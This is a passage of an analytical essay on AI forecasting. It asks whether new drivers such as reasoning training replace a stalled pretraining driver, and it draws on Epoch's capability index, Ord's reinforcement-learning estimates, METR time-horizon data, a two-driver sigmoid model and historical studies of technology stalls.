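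The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so the analysis could have missed a change. But the three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, which suit reasoning training best, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

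The bend in Epoch's index could also become sharper or disappear if the scale were stretched differently. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. But growth in METR's time horizon, which has more natural units, sped up too. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, which uses METR's revised data, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

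The overall trend in these subjects therefore continued through 2024 and probably steepened. The strong form predicts this if pretraining had really stalled.

### Had pretraining run out?

The quantity of text was not yet a limit. Caputo cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, when leading models were trained on around 15 trillion. Developers usually increase training text with roughly the square root of computing power, so twenty times as much text would support about 400 times as much computing power. Good text may have run short much sooner, as Bloomberg's sources suggested, which would reduce returns but not eliminate them.

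The returns from scaling up to GPT-4.5 also look better on Epoch's index than in the press. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, scores 104.6 in the 2025 edition, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2. GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times as much pretraining computation as GPT-3, and GPT-4.5 about ten times as much as GPT-4, so both steps gained about 11 points for each tenfold increase. These figures don't show the collapse in returns that "hitting a wall" implies. They can't prove that returns held steady, though, because the 90% interval for InstructGPT alone runs from 80 to 112 and better training methods contributed to both gains.

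GPT-4.5 disappointed largely because a cheaper model, the full version of o1, had been released two months earlier and scored higher, at 142.3. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* explains that OpenAI achieved o1's gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without using much more training computation. A company that could gain more from a small amount of reasoning training than from a tenfold larger pretraining run had good reason to put off the larger run, even if it would still have improved the model.

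OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch estimates in the newsletter Transformer that the company had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold increase in training compute, starting from GPT-4, would have needed around 10²⁷ operations, which he thinks would have occupied roughly half of the processors for three months. OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments. It instead released GPT-5, which had less pretraining than GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Josh You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027.

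The experience of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, counts against this explanation. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI spent heavily to make up for weaker methods. If he is right, the case is weak evidence of what a better-designed run of that size would have achieved, but it does show that spending alone was not enough to put xAI ahead.

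Later claims by developers favour the view that pretraining could still deliver further gains. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, credited better pretraining as well as better post-training. He said the gain over the previous version was as large as any the team had seen. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining figures since February 2026 also supports this view. Both companies were describing their own products, and OpenAI chose the test text. If their claims hold up, pretraining slowed for a while because chips were scarce and reasoning training offered more for the money. By the distinction drawn earlier, this was mostly money moving to a better option, which is weak evidence that new drivers arrive when old ones fail.

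### Adding ability or drawing it out

Reasoning training might also be less of a new driver than it seems. A base model (one that has only had pretraining) may already solve a hard problem occasionally. If it succeeds on 2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. Reasoning training that raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60% looks like a large gain in ability, even though the base model could already find the solution.

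Researchers test whether reasoning training adds new abilities by giving the base and reasoning-trained versions of a model many attempts at the same problems. In April 2025, a team at Tsinghua University reported that reasoning-trained models did better when each version had one attempt, but base models caught up and often overtook them when each had hundreds. This suggests that training had made good solutions more likely without adding new ones. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of puzzles. It solved some problems that the base version never solved, however many attempts it had, so reasoning training can add abilities, at least when developers do enough of it.

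Even when reasoning training only draws out abilities that pretraining supplied, it is useful in practice, because a user who can't check a hundred answers can't pick out the two correct ones. But if that is all it does, as Raschka holds, its gains will shrink once a model does reliably what it could already do sometimes. A forecaster who counts it as a fully independent driver of progress would then expect its gains to last longer than they will.

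### Gains bought with longer answers

Some of the gains from reasoning models come from inference scaling, since these models write far more before they answer. Hu and Tong quote Noam Brown, who worked on o1 at OpenAI, as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds improved its play as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

In October 2025 Toby Ord tried to separate the effect of longer answers from the effect of better reasoning. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it used, then read off what it would score if it used only as many tokens as the older model. The difference between the two models' scores at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of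 the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens, which raises the cost of every question by the same factor. Training, by contrast, is a cost the developer pays once and can spread over all its users.

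The split depends on how one treats length. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed about half the improvement to training and half to length, partly because it treated the reasoning model's shortest answers as no longer than the base model's, when they were about twice as long. Ord also credits length with gains that training made possible. Models without this training gain little from writing answers thirty times as long, so training deserves some of the credit for the second column as well. His result is best read as showing that most of the early improvement was available only to people who paid for long answers.

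### Ord's estimate of how far reinforcement learning can go

Later that month Ord asked what developers could expect from further reasoning training. He used two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, that OpenAI had published with o1. In one chart, about a hundred times more computation per answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more training. In a later OpenAI chart that included o3, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from 26% to 88%, which is consistent with that estimate.

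Ord then compared both with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, about one GPT generation, was worth a 1,000-fold increase in computation per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold steps as longer answers do, the equivalents of one generation are:

100× pretraining ≈ 1,000× computation per answer ≈ 1,000,000× reinforcement learning

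Scaling up reasoning training nevertheless seemed to take little extra compute, because it started so small. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much. After that, each tenfold increase multiplies the total by nearly ten. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought the other companies were close to that point, and that perhaps one more tenfold increase was possible after GPT-5 without a large rise in the total.

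Ord also offered a reason why reinforcement learning should be inefficient. Late in pretraining, a model can learn roughly three bits of information from each token. In reasoning training, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. That limits it to 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining, and the limit falls further as tasks get longer. Ord noted that these figures are upper limits and that models may learn less. One bit about how to solve problems may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of an online comment. Still, the argument gives some reason to expect narrow gains from reasoning training, which fits Epoch's finding that the acceleration is clearest in mathematics and programming.

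Critics mostly accepted Ord's account of reinforcement learning but disputed his claim that pretraining had stalled. They argued that GPT-4.5 had only about ten times GPT-4's computation, so nobody should have expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that the data centres for a hundredfold step would not be ready until 2028 or later. They saw the growth of reasoning training as a one-time boost, after which pretraining would again be the main source of progress. Ord replied that he did not dispute the scaling laws themselves. He argued that pretraining computation had been growing more than tenfold a year and was now growing less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase also seemed to bring less practical benefit. The slower growth alone would roughly halve pretraining's contribution, because a threefold increase is about half of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale.

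The numbers rest on little data, drawn from one company's charts and one mathematics contest. OpenAI had removed the figures from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the range they covered. The numbers also apply only when developers add computing power without changing the method. Researchers have a strong incentive to make reinforcement learning more efficient, for example by rewarding partial progress, and any success would change the ratios.

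Eight months after Ord wrote, Epoch's index showed no slowdown. Its reasoning trend rises in a straight line at 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. This doesn't refute Ord, because the index doesn't show whether reinforcement learning, pretraining, better methods or longer answers sustained the trend. But a forecast of slower overall progress by mid-2026, based on his analysis, would have been wrong. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* makes a similar argument about costs and expects the slowdown in 2026 or 2027, a forecast that is still unresolved.

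### Progress without reasoning models

Extending Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models gives an estimate of how much reasoning models mattered. The line stood at about 135.5 when GPT-4.5 came out, and at 6 points a year it would have reached roughly 144 by June 2026. The trend line for reasoning models had passed that level in late February 2025, so on this estimate AI would have been more than 15 months behind without them.

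Progress was uneven around the trend line of 6 points a year, however. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best non-reasoning model nearly a year later, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Over the next twelve months the top non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. Newspapers reported a slowdown in the middle of that rise. If non-reasoning models had kept this faster pace after GPT-4.5, they would have reached about 152 by June 2026, and AI would have been eight or nine months behind where it actually was.

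Both estimates are uncertain. The scores carry errors of several points, and starting the second calculation at the end of a flat year makes its result look better. Epoch also warns that the boundary between the two kinds of model is blurred, because developers increased reinforcement learning and computation per answer over the same months. Some of the later non-reasoning models may also have learned from text that reasoning models wrote. On the other hand, without reasoning models, the chips and researchers devoted to them would have gone to other work, which might have produced more progress than either line shows.

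If OpenAI had missed the idea, someone else would probably have found it within a year or so. Hu and Tong reported that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were all working on their own versions by November 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model two months later. This is good evidence that a promising idea doesn't depend on one laboratory once the field is ready for it, but it is no evidence that the field will always have one.

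### One success in one trial

A simple formula shows how far a single case should move a forecaster. Assume that every stall has the same unknown chance p of bringing a successor, and that before seeing any cases she considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession*. With no cases, it gives 1/2. One success weights each value of p in proportion to p, so the new average is ∫p² dp / ∫p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Taken at face value, the events of 2024 therefore raise her estimate from 50% to 67%.

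Even that depends on what she counts.

| What counts as a trial | Successes | Trials | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only drivers that had clearly run out, which leaves out pretraining in 2024 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining to reasoning training | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The same, plus the turn to deep learning around 2012 and to pretraining around 2018 | 3 | 3 | 4/5 |
| Those three, plus the two "AI winters" as failures | 3 | 5 | 4/7 |

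The AI winters were periods in the 1970s and late 1980s when the leading methods disappointed, funding fell, and nothing restored the earlier optimism for years. They count as failures under the strong form of the expectation, which requires a prompt replacement, so the historical record gives that form little more than even odds. Under the weak form, which requires only that a successor come eventually, they count as successes. That makes five successes in five cases, for a probability of 6/7.

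A forecast that relies on the trend surviving several stalls needs more than one past replacement as evidence. After one stall that brought a successor, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/5 chance that the next three stalls will all bring successors. If three out of three past stalls had brought successors, the chance would be 4/7.

The formula also does not account for why a success happened. OpenAI might have released o1 on the same day even if Orion had met every target, and a forecaster who believes that should raise her estimate by less than the formula gives.

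## How a series of stalling drivers can add up to a steady trend

One past replacement is weak evidence that another will come, so people who expect one often rely on the overall trend instead. METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, even though developers changed their methods during that period. Whether this is a reason to expect the trend to continue through the next change depends on how several drivers, each of which eventually flattens, combine to produce it.

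### Adding up S-curves

Suppose that AI performance grows eightfold a year and that each driver can multiply performance by 64 before it gives out. Gains that multiply are easier to follow as doublings, which add. Eightfold growth is three doublings a year and a factor of 64 is six doublings, so each driver lasts two years and the trend needs a successor every two years. In general,

doublings per year = doublings per driver / years between drivers

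Drivers of different sizes can produce the same trend if they arrive at different intervals. Growth averages eightfold a year if a driver worth 8x arrives every year, or if one worth 512x arrives every three years. A forecaster who knows only the slope of the trend therefore can't work out when the next driver is due.

Now suppose that one successor arrives a year late and nothing improves in the meantime.

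| Year | Every successor on time | One successor a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 | 64 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 4,096 |

From year 3 onwards, performance stays at an eighth of the old trend. To get back to that trend by year 5, the late driver would have to multiply performance by 512 in two years, or about 23-fold a year.

If a one-year gap followed every driver, performance would rise 64-fold every three years, an average of fourfold a year. Someone who measured it only every few years would again see a straight line. So a steady trend doesn't prove that successors arrived promptly. The trend may include the usual delays, and someone extending it has to assume only that they won't get longer.

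Real drivers also start and fade gradually. Let each one follow an S-curve, with midpoints two years apart. Writing σ(x) for the standard sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the total number of doublings by year t is

L(t) = the sum over all drivers i of 6 × σ((t − 2i) / 0.5)

Each driver now takes a little over two years to deliver the middle 80% of its gain, so the next driver starts before the previous one has finished. Growth swings between about 6-fold and 11-fold a year, but performance never strays more than about 10% from a steady exponential. Someone with ordinary, noisy measurements would see a straight line on a logarithmic chart and might take it for a single process.

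The same formula shows that the line ends with little warning. The table shows what happens from a driver's midpoint onward if no other driver follows it.

| Time since the last driver's midpoint | Growth rate at that moment | Performance compared with the full series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3x a year | 7% lower |
| 1 year | 2.4x a year | 1.7 times lower |
| 2 years | 1.2x a year | nearly 9 times lower |

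When the last driver is halfway through its gain, growth is still faster than its long-run average of eightfold, because the missing successor would have contributed almost nothing by then. Even a year later, the shortfall could be too small to distinguish from measurement error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

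A steady past trend is thus consistent both with a new driver replacing the stalled one and with nothing replacing it. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster needs information about the individual drivers.

### A model with two drivers

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, tried to separate them in METR's data. They split a model's time horizon h into a base part b, which covers pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning part r. Both depend on the model's release date d:

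h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

In their main version, b and r are both sigmoids. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and for a model without reasoning the bracket equals 1. The parts multiply, so if reasoning makes a ten-minute horizon six times longer, it does the same for a twenty-minute horizon. Ge and colleagues justify multiplying the parts by arguing that reasoning requires a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do. They call the assumption critical to their theory and say it still needs testing.

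Their Theorem 3.1 covers a simplified case with any number of drivers, k, whose inflection points are evenly spaced. A sigmoid's *inflection point* is the halfway mark to its ceiling, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Performance at time x is the product

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

The theorem puts bounds on f in each of three phases.

| Phase | Lower bound on f | Upper bound on f |
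|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | (1/5) e^(kx) e^(−αk(k+1)/2) | e^(kx) e^(−αk(k+1)/2) |
| jα ≤ x ≤ (j+1)α, for j from 0 to k−1 | (1/20) e^(−α(k−j+1)(k−j)/2) | e^(−α(k−j−1)(k−j)/2) |
| x ≥ kα | 1/4 | 1 |

In the early phase f grows exponentially at rate k, and in the last phase it is flat to within a factor of four. The bounds for the middle phase are loose, but Ge and colleagues draw an approximation from them:

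f(x) ≈ e^(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the growth rate:

ln f(x) ≈ −(α/2)(k − x/α)²

d(ln f)/dx ≈ k − x/α

With four drivers, the growth rate falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 as x passes each multiple of α. The product itself gives the reason. The logarithm of σ(x) rises with a slope of nearly 1 well before the inflection point and nearly 0 well after it, so the growth rate of f roughly equals the number of drivers that have not yet flattened. (In the middle phase the exact rate is about half a unit above the approximation, because a driver at its inflection point still grows at half speed. It falls at the same pace.)

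With a fixed stock of drivers, progress therefore slows steadily. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base, but on a logarithmic chart this is a line that bends downwards throughout. The line in the earlier example stayed straight only because new drivers kept arriving. In the theorem, all k drivers grow at full speed from the beginning, including any that nobody has invented yet, and none are added as they drop out. The theorem assumes that the stock is fixed and gives no reason to think that it is.

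When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days over the whole series since 2019. If a fixed stock of drivers were running down, the later doublings should have taken longer, which suggests that either new drivers joined or the existing ones sped up. The two-part model can fit this speedup because its reasoning term has no effect until the first reasoning models appear.

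### Where the fits put the bends

Ge and colleagues used METR's original data on 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a single sigmoid to the time horizons and found its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but put the inflection point far in the future. The date matters because a sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point. METR estimated a time horizon of around 110 minutes for Grok 4, which was released about a month after the June inflection point, so the single curve would level off at a little under four hours.

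The two-part model estimated that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. Reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026, more than six months after the last model in the data. The recent exponential growth would then have come from reasoning alone, a young technology in its period of fastest improvement, with no successor ready.

To compare the curves, Ge and colleagues calculated how far each one missed METR's estimates of the horizons.

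| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible joined curves) | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 |

These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem. The curves were scored on the same models they were fitted to, and a curve with more parameters can fit known points more closely without predicting new ones any better. Only three of the 15 models came out after June 2025, so the case for an inflection point in that month depends on Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

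The errors are also measured in minutes rather than logarithms, so the early models have almost no effect on the score. Lee gives GPT-3.5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. A curve that put it at two and a half minutes would be wrong by a factor of five, but the squared error would be only 4. A curve that missed GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% would have a squared error of nearly 190. The single sigmoid is fitted to minimise this kind of error, so it can follow the last few points closely while missing most of the earlier ones. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, where an error of a factor of five counts the same in 2022 as in 2025, so measuring its errors in minutes puts it at a disadvantage.

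The last row of the table shows how misleading the comparison can be. When its reasoning term is zero, the two-part model with exponentials becomes a single exponential, so it could have matched or beaten METR's 340. It scored 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted all the two-part models to the successes and failures on individual tasks but graded them on something else. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They did show this fragility, since two reasonable ways of fitting a sigmoid to nearly the same data placed its inflection point years apart.

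### The single curve against later models

Lee reports that METR estimated GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours in December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours two months later. Scott Alexander used the result to mock the paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He lists people who expected a trend to flatten too early, including United Nations demographers on falling birth rates and energy forecasters on solar power. He gives the Wharton team first place because the next model released after their analysis landed well above their curve. He argues that exponentials do end, but not necessarily when somebody analyses them.

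Part of the miss came from METR's revision of its test suite, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The paper used the older figures. Raising the single sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion puts it at nearly six hours, which is inside the wide interval for Opus 4.6. But in May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, nearly three times the adjusted ceiling, so the single sigmoid has failed to describe where AI progress was heading.

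The two-part model needs to be judged separately, which Alexander doesn't do. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so the result for a model released in February could not show which was more accurate. Both projections were too low. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon and doubling every seven months, as in METR's original trend, gives about six and a half hours in February and between eight and nine in May, but the measured horizons were 12 and 16 hours. Alexander also demands that anyone who predicts a plateau explain the process behind the trend. Without an explanation, he would use a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. Ge and colleagues did describe a process, and although their description is crude, combining everything from data engineering to network design into two terms, it explains why progress might slow as well as when.

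The period that could test the two-part model began in July. By then, METR's seven-month doubling trend would have reached about seven hours. If the base part could add little more, the reasoning part could at most double that figure, so the model would level off at around 15 hours, or between 20 and 25 on the revised suite. A reliable measurement well above those levels would rule out the fitted version, but METR's tasks could not provide one.

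### The limits of METR's series

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the model completes some tasks and fails others. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the suite can't determine the upper end of the estimate, so METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed the suite's 228 tasks, gives 30 hours as the longest task length available. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings from people who completed them, so it relied on an expert's estimate. METR added models to the chart as they came out, ending with Mythos in May 2026, just before the predicted bend.

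Changes in measurement methods can also alter the trend without any change in the models. The January revision cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which shortened the post-2023 doubling time from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than older ones, and some recent values fell by up to 20%. It warned that as models exhausted the task suite, the results were becoming more sensitive to such methodological choices. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous months was real.

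The growth rate has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, whose times would understate how long the tasks take others. That bias could also change the doubling time.

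But a tenfold rise in the horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their plot of estimated ability nearly matched METR's chart of time horizons, so the flat stretch in difficulty doesn't account for the long-run trend. But they see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the same pattern as shorter ones. If difficulty rises slowly or steeply over some range of longer tasks, the trend line could bend there even though every driver is working as before.

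### Measurements after July 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities continued to improve exponentially. These abilities were strongest where a computer can check the answer, and the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

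The continued growth counts against the two-part model's dates, at least for checkable work, which made up METR's original tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the update falls less than five months from the point where the two projections diverge, and estimated task lengths are less reliable than timed ones. The weak results on judgement don't support the model, because it wasn't about such tasks and low performance doesn't by itself show a plateau.

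Evidence from inside Anthropic also suggests that the stock is not running down. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises an assessment for which METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI's easily measured abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The cause is also disputed, since the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

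OpenAI measures its AI agents' success on its own researchers' work, which is messier than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a given, fairly low success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Progress on real work had therefore at least kept up with METR's original trend.

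The results are much less impressive at a higher standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would suggest. In the two-part model, progress slows at roughly that time, but four months of data from one company could show slow growth for many reasons, including a change in the tasks researchers give the agents.

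The fitted dates in the two-part model now look too early for checkable tasks, but its main claim, that progress slows unless new drivers arrive, doesn't depend on them. The dates may be too early because reasoning training had more room to grow than 15 data points could reveal, because pretraining recovered, as OpenAI's figures since February 2026 suggest, or because a new driver joined them. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that METR's graph doesn't show how developers achieved the gains, and he credits much of the recent advance to tools built around the language model, such as code interpreters and programs that check its work. METR's line would look the same whether a successor has already arrived, as his account implies, or reasoning training merely lasted longer than the two-part model allowed and the next successor is still to come.

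## What other technologies did when their improvement stalled

AI has had too few stalls to establish how often a stalled driver gets a successor, and the latest supposed stall may not have happened yet. Many stalls in older technologies are over, and economists and marketing scholars have measured some of them year by year.

### What a fair test needs

Either side can support its case by choosing its examples. Someone who expects a new paradigm can point to lighting, where electric lamps followed gas and LEDs followed older electric lamps. A doubter can point to airliners, which fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. A fair test follows a function that people want, such as lighting or holding two boards together, from one device to the next. Lighting, for example, kept improving long after candles had stopped.

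The researcher also has to choose the measure before looking at the results, because different measures can give very different answers. *The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2021) describes how American manufacturers switched around 1890 from nails cut out of metal strips to nails made of wire. Wire nails cost more per pound, which would look like a setback, but they cost less per nail because they were thinner, with about 150 two-inch nails to the pound instead of 85. Output per worker improved much more than price did. A blacksmith needed about a minute to forge one nail, and a worker who minds seven modern machines makes about 3,500 in that time. The real price of a nail fell only about tenfold between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century.

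After choosing the function and the measure, the researcher has to include every stall, whether or not improvement resumed. She also needs to record how long each stall lasted and how fast improvement was afterwards, because a late or slow successor doesn't satisfy the strong form of the expectation. The closest studies meet only some of these requirements.

### Steps and long waits

The published article *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) found that the performance of 14 technologies in four markets tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once and sometimes never crossed. These findings contradict the usual textbook account, in which each technology follows an S-curve and a new one starts below the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Sood and Tellis had also tested that account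 on performance data for 23 technologies in *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004).

A new technology can overtake an old one more than once, as happened with computer monitors. Liquid crystal displays first beat cathode ray tubes on screen resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. A forecaster who declared the tubes finished in 1996 would have been a few years early.

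Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this finding into a forecasting model called *Step And Wait*. They used 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer storage, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, measured by the attribute that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

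The model forecasts the size of a technology's next step and the wait before it. Leaving out the extra variables that can adjust the forecast, the expected wait is

next wait = K × (b + T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) / (K × n + a − 1)

Here T₁ to Tₙ are the technology's own past waits, and K, a and b are constants estimated from all the technologies together. With invented values of K = 1, a = 3 and b = 10, a technology with no history would have an expected wait of 10/2 = 5 years. After four waits of two years each, the forecast would fall to 18/6 = 3 years, and after many more two-year waits it would approach two years. The forecast depends on data from other technologies at first and increasingly on the technology's own record.

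Dividing the average step by the average wait gives a long-run growth rate. The estimates differ enormously, even within one market.

| Technology | Year introduced | Average wait | Average step | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1879 | 19.73 years | 12% | about 1% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 1932 | 14.02 years | 31% | 2% |
| LEDs | 1965 | 3.63 years | 40% | 9% |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | 1.25 years | 42% | 32% |
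| Optical storage | 1982 | 10.83 years | 260% | 13% |

Even magnetic storage improved more slowly than its reputation suggests. Under "Kryder's law," the density of data on hard drives doubles every 13 months, but Sood and colleagues found that doubling took 28 months.

They tested the model by fitting it to earlier years and forecasting the last five, 2005 to 2009. They tested several rival methods the same way, including one that assumed no improvement. The table gives the median error across technologies, both on a logarithmic scale and as a multiple.

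| Forecasting method | Median error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Extend an exponential trend | 0.45 | 1.57 times |
| Assume no change | 0.24 | 1.27 times |
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 times |

Forecasts that assumed no progress at all were more accurate than forecasts that extended the trend. This was still true when Sood and colleagues gave the exponential model additional information, such as the number of competing technologies, which cut its error to 0.30. The same information cut the error of the Step And Wait model to 0.13.

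This result counts against extending trends automatically, but the median favours methods that predict little change. Many of the technologies stood still for much of the five years, and a forecast of no change gets those exactly right. With the additional information, Step And Wait had no measurable error for five of the 25, almost certainly because it predicted no step and none came. For LEDs and laser printers, it missed by a factor of about four. The median doesn't show misses like these, which matter most to someone worried about a sudden advance.

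The flat periods may also be partly due to how progress was measured. Sood and colleagues assumed that manufacturers announced every improvement and that nothing changed between one recorded step and the next. They left out the cost to buyers, so a lamp that became cheaper or lasted longer without giving more light per watt would appear to have stalled.

One result from Sood and colleagues favours the view that a replacement will come. Newer technologies tend to improve in larger steps after shorter waits, and the correlation between a technology's growth rate and calendar time is above 0.6. Sood and colleagues had predicted this because modern inventors have more money, more colleagues and better tools. If the trend also applied to replacements, relying on old cases such as lighting would lead us to overestimate present-day gaps.

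The trend has large exceptions. Magnetic storage dates from 1937 and has the shortest wait in the table, while optical storage arrived 45 years later and typically went more than ten years between steps. Young technologies also tend to look quicker because their records are short and the formula for the next wait uses only waits that have ended. Three of the 25 technologies entered between 2002 and 2004, and the data stop in 2009, so none of these three could have shown a completed wait of ten years.

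The study also found that technologies with more rivals improved in smaller steps after longer waits. Sood and colleagues had suggested that this could happen because rivals divide the available money and researchers. A long list of candidates therefore doesn't guarantee a quick successor.

### Why these waits are not gaps

Each of these waits is between improvements in the same technology. For magnetic storage, the average wait was 1.25 years. The expectation about AI instead concerns how long it takes a new paradigm to replace a stalled driver. When a technology resumes improving after a flat period, the old driver has started working again, as pretraining may have done at OpenAI in 2026.

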